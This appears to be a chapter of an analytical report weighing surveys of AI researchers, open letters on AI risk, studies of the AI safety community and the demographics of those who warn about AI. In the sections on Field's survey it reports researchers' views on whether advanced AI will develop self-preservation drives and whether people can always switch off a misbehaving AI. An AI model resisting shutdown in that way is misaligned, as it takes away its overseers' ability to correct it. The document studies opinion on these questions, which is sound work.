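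## Surveys of AI researchers and risk experts

Warnings from famous researchers such as Hinton and Bengio are poor evidence of how common such fears are among the people who build and study AI. Critics could more plausibly call the alarm disproportionate if almost nobody in the field shared it, and would find it harder to trace the alarm to a few donors and executives if many did. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, and their headline results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, about half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

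### The surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, polling authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, and Grace defends the survey methods in the project's *FAQ*. The project collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The most detailed press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

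*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL), analyses answers that more than 4,000 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveys a much smaller group on what they believed about AI as well as how worried they were. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between.

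| Survey | People invited | Response | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | About 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 15%; 2,778 people | Probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round, from Portfolio | 19,874 authors from the same six | 10%; 1,580 analysed | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
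| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 authors of AI preprints, chosen at random | 7.6% started; 4,260 analysed | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% gave existential risk |
| Field | 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference | 10%; 111 people | Agreement with nine statements about AI | 77% want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | 826 specialists by email or nomination; others through an open form and professional networks | 20% of the 826; 272 people in all | Probability of "catastrophic" harm from 24 risks within five years | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

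### Why the headline results differ

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its main question. The general version asks how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a way that is about as lasting and severe. The second version asks about a human inability to control advanced AI, and the third adds a limit of 100 years. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

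Suppose a researcher thinks that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, but is nearly certain that it will fill the next election with fake videos. That person could honestly tell AI Impacts "10%" and write "misinformation" for UCL. Portfolio makes much the same point, and the AI Impacts responses support it. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI helping to spread false information over the next 30 years, but only 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment in the same survey was 10%. Most of the apparent contradiction therefore probably comes from the questions and not from the choice of respondents.

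The 3% is also less striking beside the other categories, none of which was large. Malicious use came first with 10.6%. Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, but such low figures don't show that AI researchers are unconcerned about bias. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, and some of the people counted there probably had much the same fear. At most 10.4% of the answers fell under any of the four categories, about as many as mentioned malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story".

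O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. This goes further than their question supports, because knowing someone's greatest worry doesn't tell you how serious their other worries are. They also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, but people can think that and still be seriously concerned about the risks. In a survey by Bao and colleagues, which the UCL paper discusses, 41% of AI scientists rated both the risks and the benefits as high.

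A high estimate of the danger does not commit a researcher to a particular policy either. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% said the current pace and 34% said a slower one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted after the incidents of summer 2026, but comparing the two results can't establish this unless the surveys had similar respondents and questions.

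### Whether the estimates doubled

The median answer to AI Impacts' general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the perceived risk may have changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median in this range tends to be either 5% or 10%, and a few respondents can move it from one to the other.

Something like this seems to have happened in the 2022 round, when the general version had a median of 5% and the version about losing control had 10%, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could bring about the outcome. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* attributes the gap to different people answering the two versions and the median being close to the divide between lower and higher answers. The same caution applies to the latest median. With all three versions combined, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%, so the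 median would have dropped below 10% if two in every hundred had answered a little lower. The 26% who gave at least 25% are better evidence that serious concern is common, because that figure doesn't depend on where the middle respondent falls.

Respondents were even less consistent about when advanced AI will arrive. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be fairly close. Portfolio reports that the research team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

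Grace doesn't claim that such answers are reliable forecasts. She says in the AI Impacts defence that people often assumed nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and that the survey disproves this. She is right, and her claim is more modest than what most headlines make of the numbers. The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when published, and they probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, since the project's own 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

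### The complaint about funding and framing

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects the main objections to the 2023 round. Backers of effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, had funded AI Impacts, and some researchers suspected that this influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging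 Face, objected that the list of leading venues left out AI ethics conferences.

Grace's reply mostly concerns who responds to the survey. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders, hoping to reach people without strong feelings. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. She also says that money for this work is easy to find and that much of it goes to the respondents, which leaves AI Impacts little reason to please donors.

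People who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same figure as everyone else. The median is therefore unlikely to be the result of committed worriers responding in large numbers, but it is also less impressive as expert opinion.

Dietterich's point about assumptions doesn't apply to the general version of the extinction question, which doesn't require respondents to assume anything about future machines. But framing can affect answers in other ways. The most striking evidence comes from Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. They first told one group how unlikely some other events are (lightning, for instance, kills about one person in 300,000), and had its members state each probability as one chance in some number. That group's estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower.

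Grace replies that she knows of only one study with this result, and that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1% when asked for a percentage, not 5%. Her second point is good, especially as many respondents entered 10% or more. But nobody has established which format gets closer to what people believe, so critics can still fairly say that a percentage scale favours large answers.

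Grace also acknowledges that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. She thinks they may assign little of the probability to literal extinction. The newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the result.

Grace is less fair to the UCL survey when she compares its 4% response rate with her 15%. Her figure counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% counts only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. The UCL rate was 7.6% if everyone who started the survey is counted. AI Impacts' own rate fell to 10% in 2024, or 8% after it removed people it had invited by mistake. In 2023, Grace compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents and found no difference large enough to matter much. The UCL paper has no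 such check. But about nine in ten of the people invited to each survey in 2024 did not answer, so neither team can be sure what they think.

### Two clusters of belief

Field's survey is small, but it is the one designed to find out why experts disagree. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Field used a language model to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

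Field then calculated how the ratings of each pair of statements correlated across respondents, and linked any two with a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. The linked statements formed two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought that future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that talk of catastrophic risks was overstated, and that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Those who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the controllable-tool view generally wanted artificial general intelligence sooner.

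These clusters group opinions rather than people. Field didn't sort respondents into two camps or count how many held every belief in a cluster. Of the respondents, 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them (78% in the paper's abstract). These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, one from each cluster. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. The 77% is therefore a weak measure of alarm, because a respondent could agree that researchers should be concerned while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

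The split over whether AI will be a tool or an agent resembles one in the scheme of doomers, worriers and dismissers, where people's theories of intelligence divided them more clearly than their probability estimates did. Field's statements are more specific, so they are easier to argue about. For example, 35% of respondents thought people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, which is partly an engineering question. Almost all the safety researchers disagreed, with an average rating of 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics and 2.7 for people in industry.

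### Whether unfamiliarity causes low concern

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that AI systems would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the concept, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, leaving about 16% who knew a little.

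People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. This would support Yampolskiy, who listed ignorance of the literature among the reasons people doubt the danger.

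The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of the association may come from the handful of safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their job and probably took the job because they were worried. Among everyone else, disbelief could be the cause of unfamiliarity, since people seldom read much about a danger they don't believe in. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with some concepts from ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that concern comes from not knowing enough about how the systems work.

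People can also have met an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, though most of them can't have known the usual name for the argument.

Field's experiment is a better test of cause and effect because it randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. When respondents rated the nine statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Only 87 people gave second ratings, about 22 for each reading. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a semester's course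 might change more minds.

AI Impacts' data also suggest that familiarity matters little. Respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave only similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had thought less about them, whose median was still 5%. Unfamiliarity does accompany low concern in Field's survey and may cause some of it, but there is no good evidence yet that most sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

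### Risk specialists and forecasters

The Delphi study produced the most alarming numbers, partly because of how its panel was chosen. Saeri and colleagues recruited people with experience in AI risk or governance, or with publications on it, and let some nominate themselves. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. Even with "pragmatic mitigations", the panel put the chance of catastrophe from each risk at 5% or more.

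"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so very expensive fraud could qualify. A $10 billion threshold proved too low in pilot testing because some harms already exceeded it. None of the survey's figures is an estimate of the probability of extinction, and they can't be compared with AI Impacts' median. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it, and that experts who rate only their own specialities may be more worried still. For some risks, the average comes from as few as 34 people.

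When the panel had to choose priorities, its answers looked more like UCL's. Each expert picked three top concerns, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, ahead of power centralisation with 24%. No single fear dominated, even among these specialists in AI risk, and asking only for priorities would have missed the high probabilities they gave.

According to Saeri and colleagues, experts in a subject often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though part of the gap comes from definitions, since one tournament required about 800 million deaths rather than one million. The experts know more about the technology, but the forecasters have a record of estimating probabilities well, and it isn't obvious which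 matters more for an event without precedent.

The Delphi panel still disagreed after three rounds of feedback, most of all about the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what divides them, might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute has already tried this on AI risk, and Rosenberg and colleagues published the work in 2025 as a study of the method's "limits".

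The institute also asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and scores them as the results come in, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the institute's panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Within a few years the scores should show which group judged the pace of AI better, and that would be a reason to give more weight to that group's other forecasts, including those about catastrophe.

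## Open letters, interviews and fieldwork

An open letter can't show what share of AI researchers agree with it, however many people sign it, because nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign. Survey researchers choose whom to ask and can report how many people didn't answer. A signature shows that someone was willing to put their name to a text on a particular date. It is weaker evidence that they believed every line, and it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is or why they signed.

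### Four texts and their signatories

| Text | Organiser | What people signed | Signatures | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | A call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 50,000 within two months | Invited researchers and industry figures, then the public |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | A sentence making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds | AI scientists, heads of AI companies, academics in other fields |
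| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 700 at launch, later over 50,000 | Scientists, politicians, broadcasters, religious leaders, celebrities |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI helped with the wording | A request that the US government support work on tools for slowing AI development | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 by early August | Staff of AI companies |

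Struckman and Kupiec report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the Pause letter. Those names gave the letter its credibility. Most of the other 50,000 signatories presumably signed because they had heard about it, so the number of signatures reflects publicity at least as much as expert opinion.

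The Center for AI Safety was more selective. It required signatories to confirm their work email addresses and published only names that met a certain standard, because it thought this would give the list more authority. This kept out pranksters, but it also let the centre choose how eminent the list would look. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) leads with Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, then mentions philosophers, legal scholars, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists. Many of the signatories were therefore experts in something other than AI. According to the centre's *Statement on AI Risk*, one purpose was to create "common knowledge", so that people who took the most severe risks seriously would know how many others did too. A list of names can serve that purpose even if it can't be used to estimate what percentage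 of people hold that view.

The 2025 statement drew signatories from a much wider public. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 at the launch on 22 October, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000 that same day, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number at over 50,000. Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also names five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry. Rice and Bannon agree on very little else, so the list is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. Most of the signatories have no special knowledge of the subject, though, so their support is weak evidence that superintelligence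 would be dangerous.

The signatories of Pacing the Frontier do have that knowledge. The GitHub user akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a copy of the list from launch day, when 533 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. At launch, 267 people, nearly a quarter, had signed anonymously. Readers can look up the others, but have to trust the organisers that those 267 exist and work at the companies listed.

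These employees signed alongside the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most employees therefore probably risked little by signing, though the number who withheld their names suggests that some weren't sure. A junior engineer's signature below Amodei's is weaker evidence of independent alarm than Coxon's resignation, which came six weeks after he too had signed.

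### What the signatories meant

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, set out to learn what the first signatories of the Pause letter believed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails and interviewed 21 signatories. Almost none of the respondents had expected a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signatory, who asked to remain anonymous, hadn't read the whole letter.

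They had signed mainly to get someone's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference even though a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, thought the letter would make it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the market. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that people weigh up a document like this and sign if it is right on average.

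Their worries also differed. Several feared a flood of convincing falsehoods, and most mentioned lost jobs. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya and called the release of poorly understood systems "bad engineering". Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher, feared extinction and argued that nobody should build a technology with even a 1% chance of causing it. Most of those who spoke to the students did not share Koppel's view, so a critic or advocate who treated every signature as support for it would be wrong.

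These interviews support Weiss-Blatt's complaint that many professors who sign such letters lend their credibility to a fear they don't share. But Winfield and Vardi also knowingly used the institute's publicity to promote their own concerns. Their participation also makes it harder to attribute the whole alarm to effective altruists, since many other people also support regulating the technology companies.

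A list of names could not have revealed any of this, but 37 people can't represent 50,000. They came from the early, mostly invited group, and the extra emails to MIT favoured a university where Max Tegmark, the institute's president, is a professor. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves. By the time of the interviews, critics had spent weeks attacking the letter as science fiction, so participants had a reason to distance themselves from its more dramatic passages. The students, who wrote the study for a course and without peer review, acknowledge the small sample and selection bias. The study shows that signatories had very different reasons for signing, but not how common each reason was.

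The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement left less room for disagreement, but Bruce Schneier signed it without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Schneier, who later co-wrote the essay on doomsayers, reformers and warriors, explained this within days in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, after headlines about experts warning of extinction. He thought AI posed a risk similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, one "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had taken the statement to mean that.

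The newspapers did not invent the word "extinction", which is in the sentence. But the sentence also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and many people who want governments to prevent these don't expect either to kill everyone. Someone who focused on that comparison could read the sentence as Schneier did. He signed in good faith without holding the belief that is supposed to define a "doomer" in the widest sense, which is a problem for that definition. Nobody has interviewed the other signatories systematically, so the number who share his reading is unknown.

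Others signed because of several harms at once. Scott Niekum, who runs a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that works on safe robots, said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that the threats ranged from near-term effects on minorities to longer-term catastrophe. The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) lists economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security and "even potential human extinction" among the concerns. A person could sign because of any of these, so Bannon and Hinton may have had different concerns in mind.

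Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the employees' letter asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Its supporters and critics sometimes suggest that it asked for more. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don’t want a pause".

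That is too sweeping, judging by the signatories' 70 public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow a "deadly race" if it is to survive, and his colleague David Clyde feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the present pace was dangerous. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing a heavy-handed measure that might never be necessary. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that slowing down meant moving more effort into safety research rather than doing less research overall. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave what he called "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he was wary of both regulatory capture and governments.

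All of them could honestly sign, because a person can support preparing for a slowdown without wanting one. Only about 6% of signatories commented, and people with strong or unusual opinions were probably more likely to comment. Still, a headline saying that a thousand AI workers want a slowdown would be wrong about several of them.

### How the AI safety community decides what it knows

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how ideas about AI risk spread among the people who work on it. They treat AI safety as a community with its own epistemic culture, meaning the habits and institutions through which a group produces knowledge and decides which claims to trust. They trace how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and examine four activities through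 which members develop and spread these ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

These activities could reinforce one another. A student might discover the extinction argument on a forum, follow career advice into a fellowship, and win a prize from judges who already accept the argument. The winning paper could then inform a forecast that persuades the next student on the forum. The same few donors might pay for several of these steps. Most of the AI safety researchers in Field's survey, for example, came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

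According to an announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the main claim is that this culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Someone who joins to save humanity has a moral reason to work on AI risk, and may find it painful to conclude that the risk is small. Ahmed also explains that these claims spread when members take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations and bring the community's assumptions with them.

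The publicity for a podcast interview with Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, goes further, describing a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", much of it coming from American hostility to China. The comments on Pacing the Frontier only partly fit this description. Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared an arms race with China, and Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. But Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China on safety, and all three asked for an international effort by signing the text.

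Researchers outside AI safety also have moral convictions. Many epidemiologists want to prevent disease and many AI ethicists want to reduce discrimination, and their findings can still be right. The important question is whether a community would notice if it were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues leave parallel communities, including those that work on present harms, largely out of their analysis so that they can describe AI safety in detail. That is sensible for a description, but it means they can't show that AI safety is more self-reinforcing than AI ethics or any other young field with a few large funders.

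Members and sympathetic observers have made some of the same criticisms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* grants that people worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside the universities, escaping some of academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. It also gives a reason not to treat work outside universities as second-rate: an academic laboratory could have afforded to train the first GPT model in 2018, but OpenAI did it. This is a fair defence of such work, but it does not address the worry that people who share a forum, an employer and a funder may repeat one another's mistakes.

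For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked AI safety researchers whether their community had made, or was making, any big mistakes. The interviewer also asked them to reason from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, an instruction that would hardly be necessary if deference were rare. The precaution is reasonable, because if nineteen of twenty researchers are repeating the twentieth's estimate of a risk, their agreement is worth about as much as one estimate. Interviewers can also ask people how they reached a number, which neither a signature nor most surveys can reveal. However, these interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, with questions that changed along the way, and people who had left the field in disagreement might have described its mistakes quite differently.

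Some of the activities that Ahmed and colleagues describe could also correct errors. Dated forecasts can be publicly shown to be wrong. A prize competition can reward people for repeating a community's beliefs or for attacking them, and finding out which it did requires reading the winning entries.

### The co-authorship network

Häggström's account of two research communities that despise each other rested on his reading and conversations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for the same division in the record of who writes papers with whom. They worked as follows:

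1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.
2. They kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and that a language model judged to be mainly about one of the two fields. This left 6,442.
3. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms. A score of 1 made it pure safety, 0 made it pure ethics, and anything between made it mixed.
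4. They scored authors by combining the scores of their papers, and dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.
5. They joined any two authors who had written a paper together, and calculated what share of these links connected people in the same field.

Network researchers call this share homophily. Here it was 83.1%, which Roytburg and Miller present as evidence of deep insularity. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, it would have been about 50%, since the two groups are similar in size.

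Roytburg and Miller say that the 83.1% counts collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their own definitions rule this out. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be purely about both fields, so the figure for pure authors would be 100%. The roughly one link in six that crosses the divide must involve mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The calculation presumably assigns them to whichever field they lean towards. So about half of the people who publish repeatedly in this area have used the vocabulary of both fields, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities.

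The method also pulls co-authors towards the same label, because the keywords of a joint paper count towards both of their scores. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random among authors, but shuffling removes this effect instead of measuring it. Their second network avoids the problem by linking papers that share an author and labelling each paper by its own keywords. Its homophily was 71.2%, which is a safer estimate and still well above the roughly 50% expected by chance.

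Other results are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of authors through a chain of at most five shared papers, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the field labels at random. But they could connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Part of the apparent gap between the fields is therefore due to ethics itself being scattered. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields, but most networks depend heavily on a few well-connected people, and the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

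The study also can't show whether the two sides read each other. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that ideas may pass between people who never collaborate. They also left out preprints and company reports, where much AI safety work appears.

The network also doesn't separate people who fear extinction from people who don't, because its safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "guardrails" and "testing" as well as "existential risk". Someone who stops chatbots from giving out dangerous recipes therefore counts as a safety researcher whatever they think about superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine an even broader definition, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They argue that this definition conflicts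 with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their field. If Roytburg and Miller had adopted this broader definition, most of their ethics papers would have counted as safety papers, and much of the gap would have disappeared without any change in who worked with whom.

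## Who speaks: sex, ethnicity, age, region and occupation

Critics often say that the people who warn about AI are mostly white men from the technology industry. Adrien Book opens *Men Are Scared of AI*, in The Sociable, with this observation, and then explains the warnings by the psychology of such men. All six advocates in the earlier table are men, though six examples can't establish a proportion. The claim matters to the wider dispute because, if only one narrow group were alarmed, its interests or blind spots would be a plausible explanation for the alarm.

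Researchers have measured several potentially relevant groups, including people whom journalists quote, people who sign open letters, survey respondents and members of the effective altruism movement. A figure for one group can't be applied to another, because the groups only partly overlap. Most effective altruists never speak to a reporter, and Hinton, who often does, came to the subject from outside the movement.

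### Whom journalists quote

AKAS, a consultancy that studies news audiences, analysed 5 million online articles from 2023 that mentioned AI. It found that English-language media had quoted five men eight times as often as they had quoted, in total, the 42 women on *Time* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The men were Musk, Altman, Hinton, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

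This comparison is lopsided because it sets a few of the most famous men in technology against a whole list of women, including the singer Grimes and the politician Margrethe Vestager. Most of the men on *Time*'s list may have had little coverage too. Reporters also cover Musk for many reasons besides AI.

The consultancy AKAS has a broader and more informative figure. In an article that Simon Fraser University has posted online, it reports that AI news in English-speaking countries quoted men 3.7 times as often as women during most of 2023, which gives women about 21% of the quotations. Women make up less than a quarter of AI professionals worldwide, according to Euronews (2026). Journalists as a whole therefore seem to have quoted women roughly in line with their share of the field, while the extreme imbalance is among the few people quoted most widely.

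An older Oxford study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, searched 114 news outlets up to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. Only 18 of the 300 (6%) were women, and they received 6.7% of the mentions, so the press did not underrepresent women relative to the sample. The eight American women received 11.4% of the American mentions, but the ten British women received only 1.4% of the British ones. In the American data, women received about four times as many mentions as men after the researchers allowed for citations, field, career length and industry ties. With only eight women in the American sample, one or two well-known names could account for this difference.

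Ties to industry mattered far more. The 16% of academics with such ties received 64.8% of the mentions but 18.3% of the citations. Twelve people received nearly two-thirds of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties. More than half of the 300 academics did not appear in the news at all. Journalists told the researchers that they tend to go back to anyone who speaks well, and technology companies have large press offices. But companies also like to hire academics who are already famous, so some of their fame may predate the job.

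Both studies cover AI news in general, so an academic quoted about medical scans counts as much as one who warns of extinction. The Reuters Institute's data also end three years before ChatGPT's release. The studies are good evidence of who can easily reach the press, but only indirect evidence of who uses that access to warn of existential risk.

### Effective altruists and specialists in AI risk

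The effective altruism movement surveys itself regularly, and 2,078 people responded in 2024. Of those who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and the rest were non-binary or described themselves in another way. The share of women has been between 22% and 30% in every survey since 2014. Three-quarters of respondents were white, down from 83% in 2018, and about a tenth were Asian. The median age was 31, up from 25 a decade earlier. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

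Nobody has a membership list to check these figures against, and people on the edge of the movement probably respond less often than its enthusiasts. The number of respondents also dropped by about 40% between 2022 and 2024. In addition, the figures describe effective altruists, not AI safety researchers specifically. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and some have no particular interest in AI.

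Women in the survey were more likely than men to have chosen communication as their main way of having an impact, while men were more likely to have chosen research. A lack of interest in communicating therefore can't alone explain a shortage of women speaking for the movement on camera, although much communications work involves getting other people quoted.

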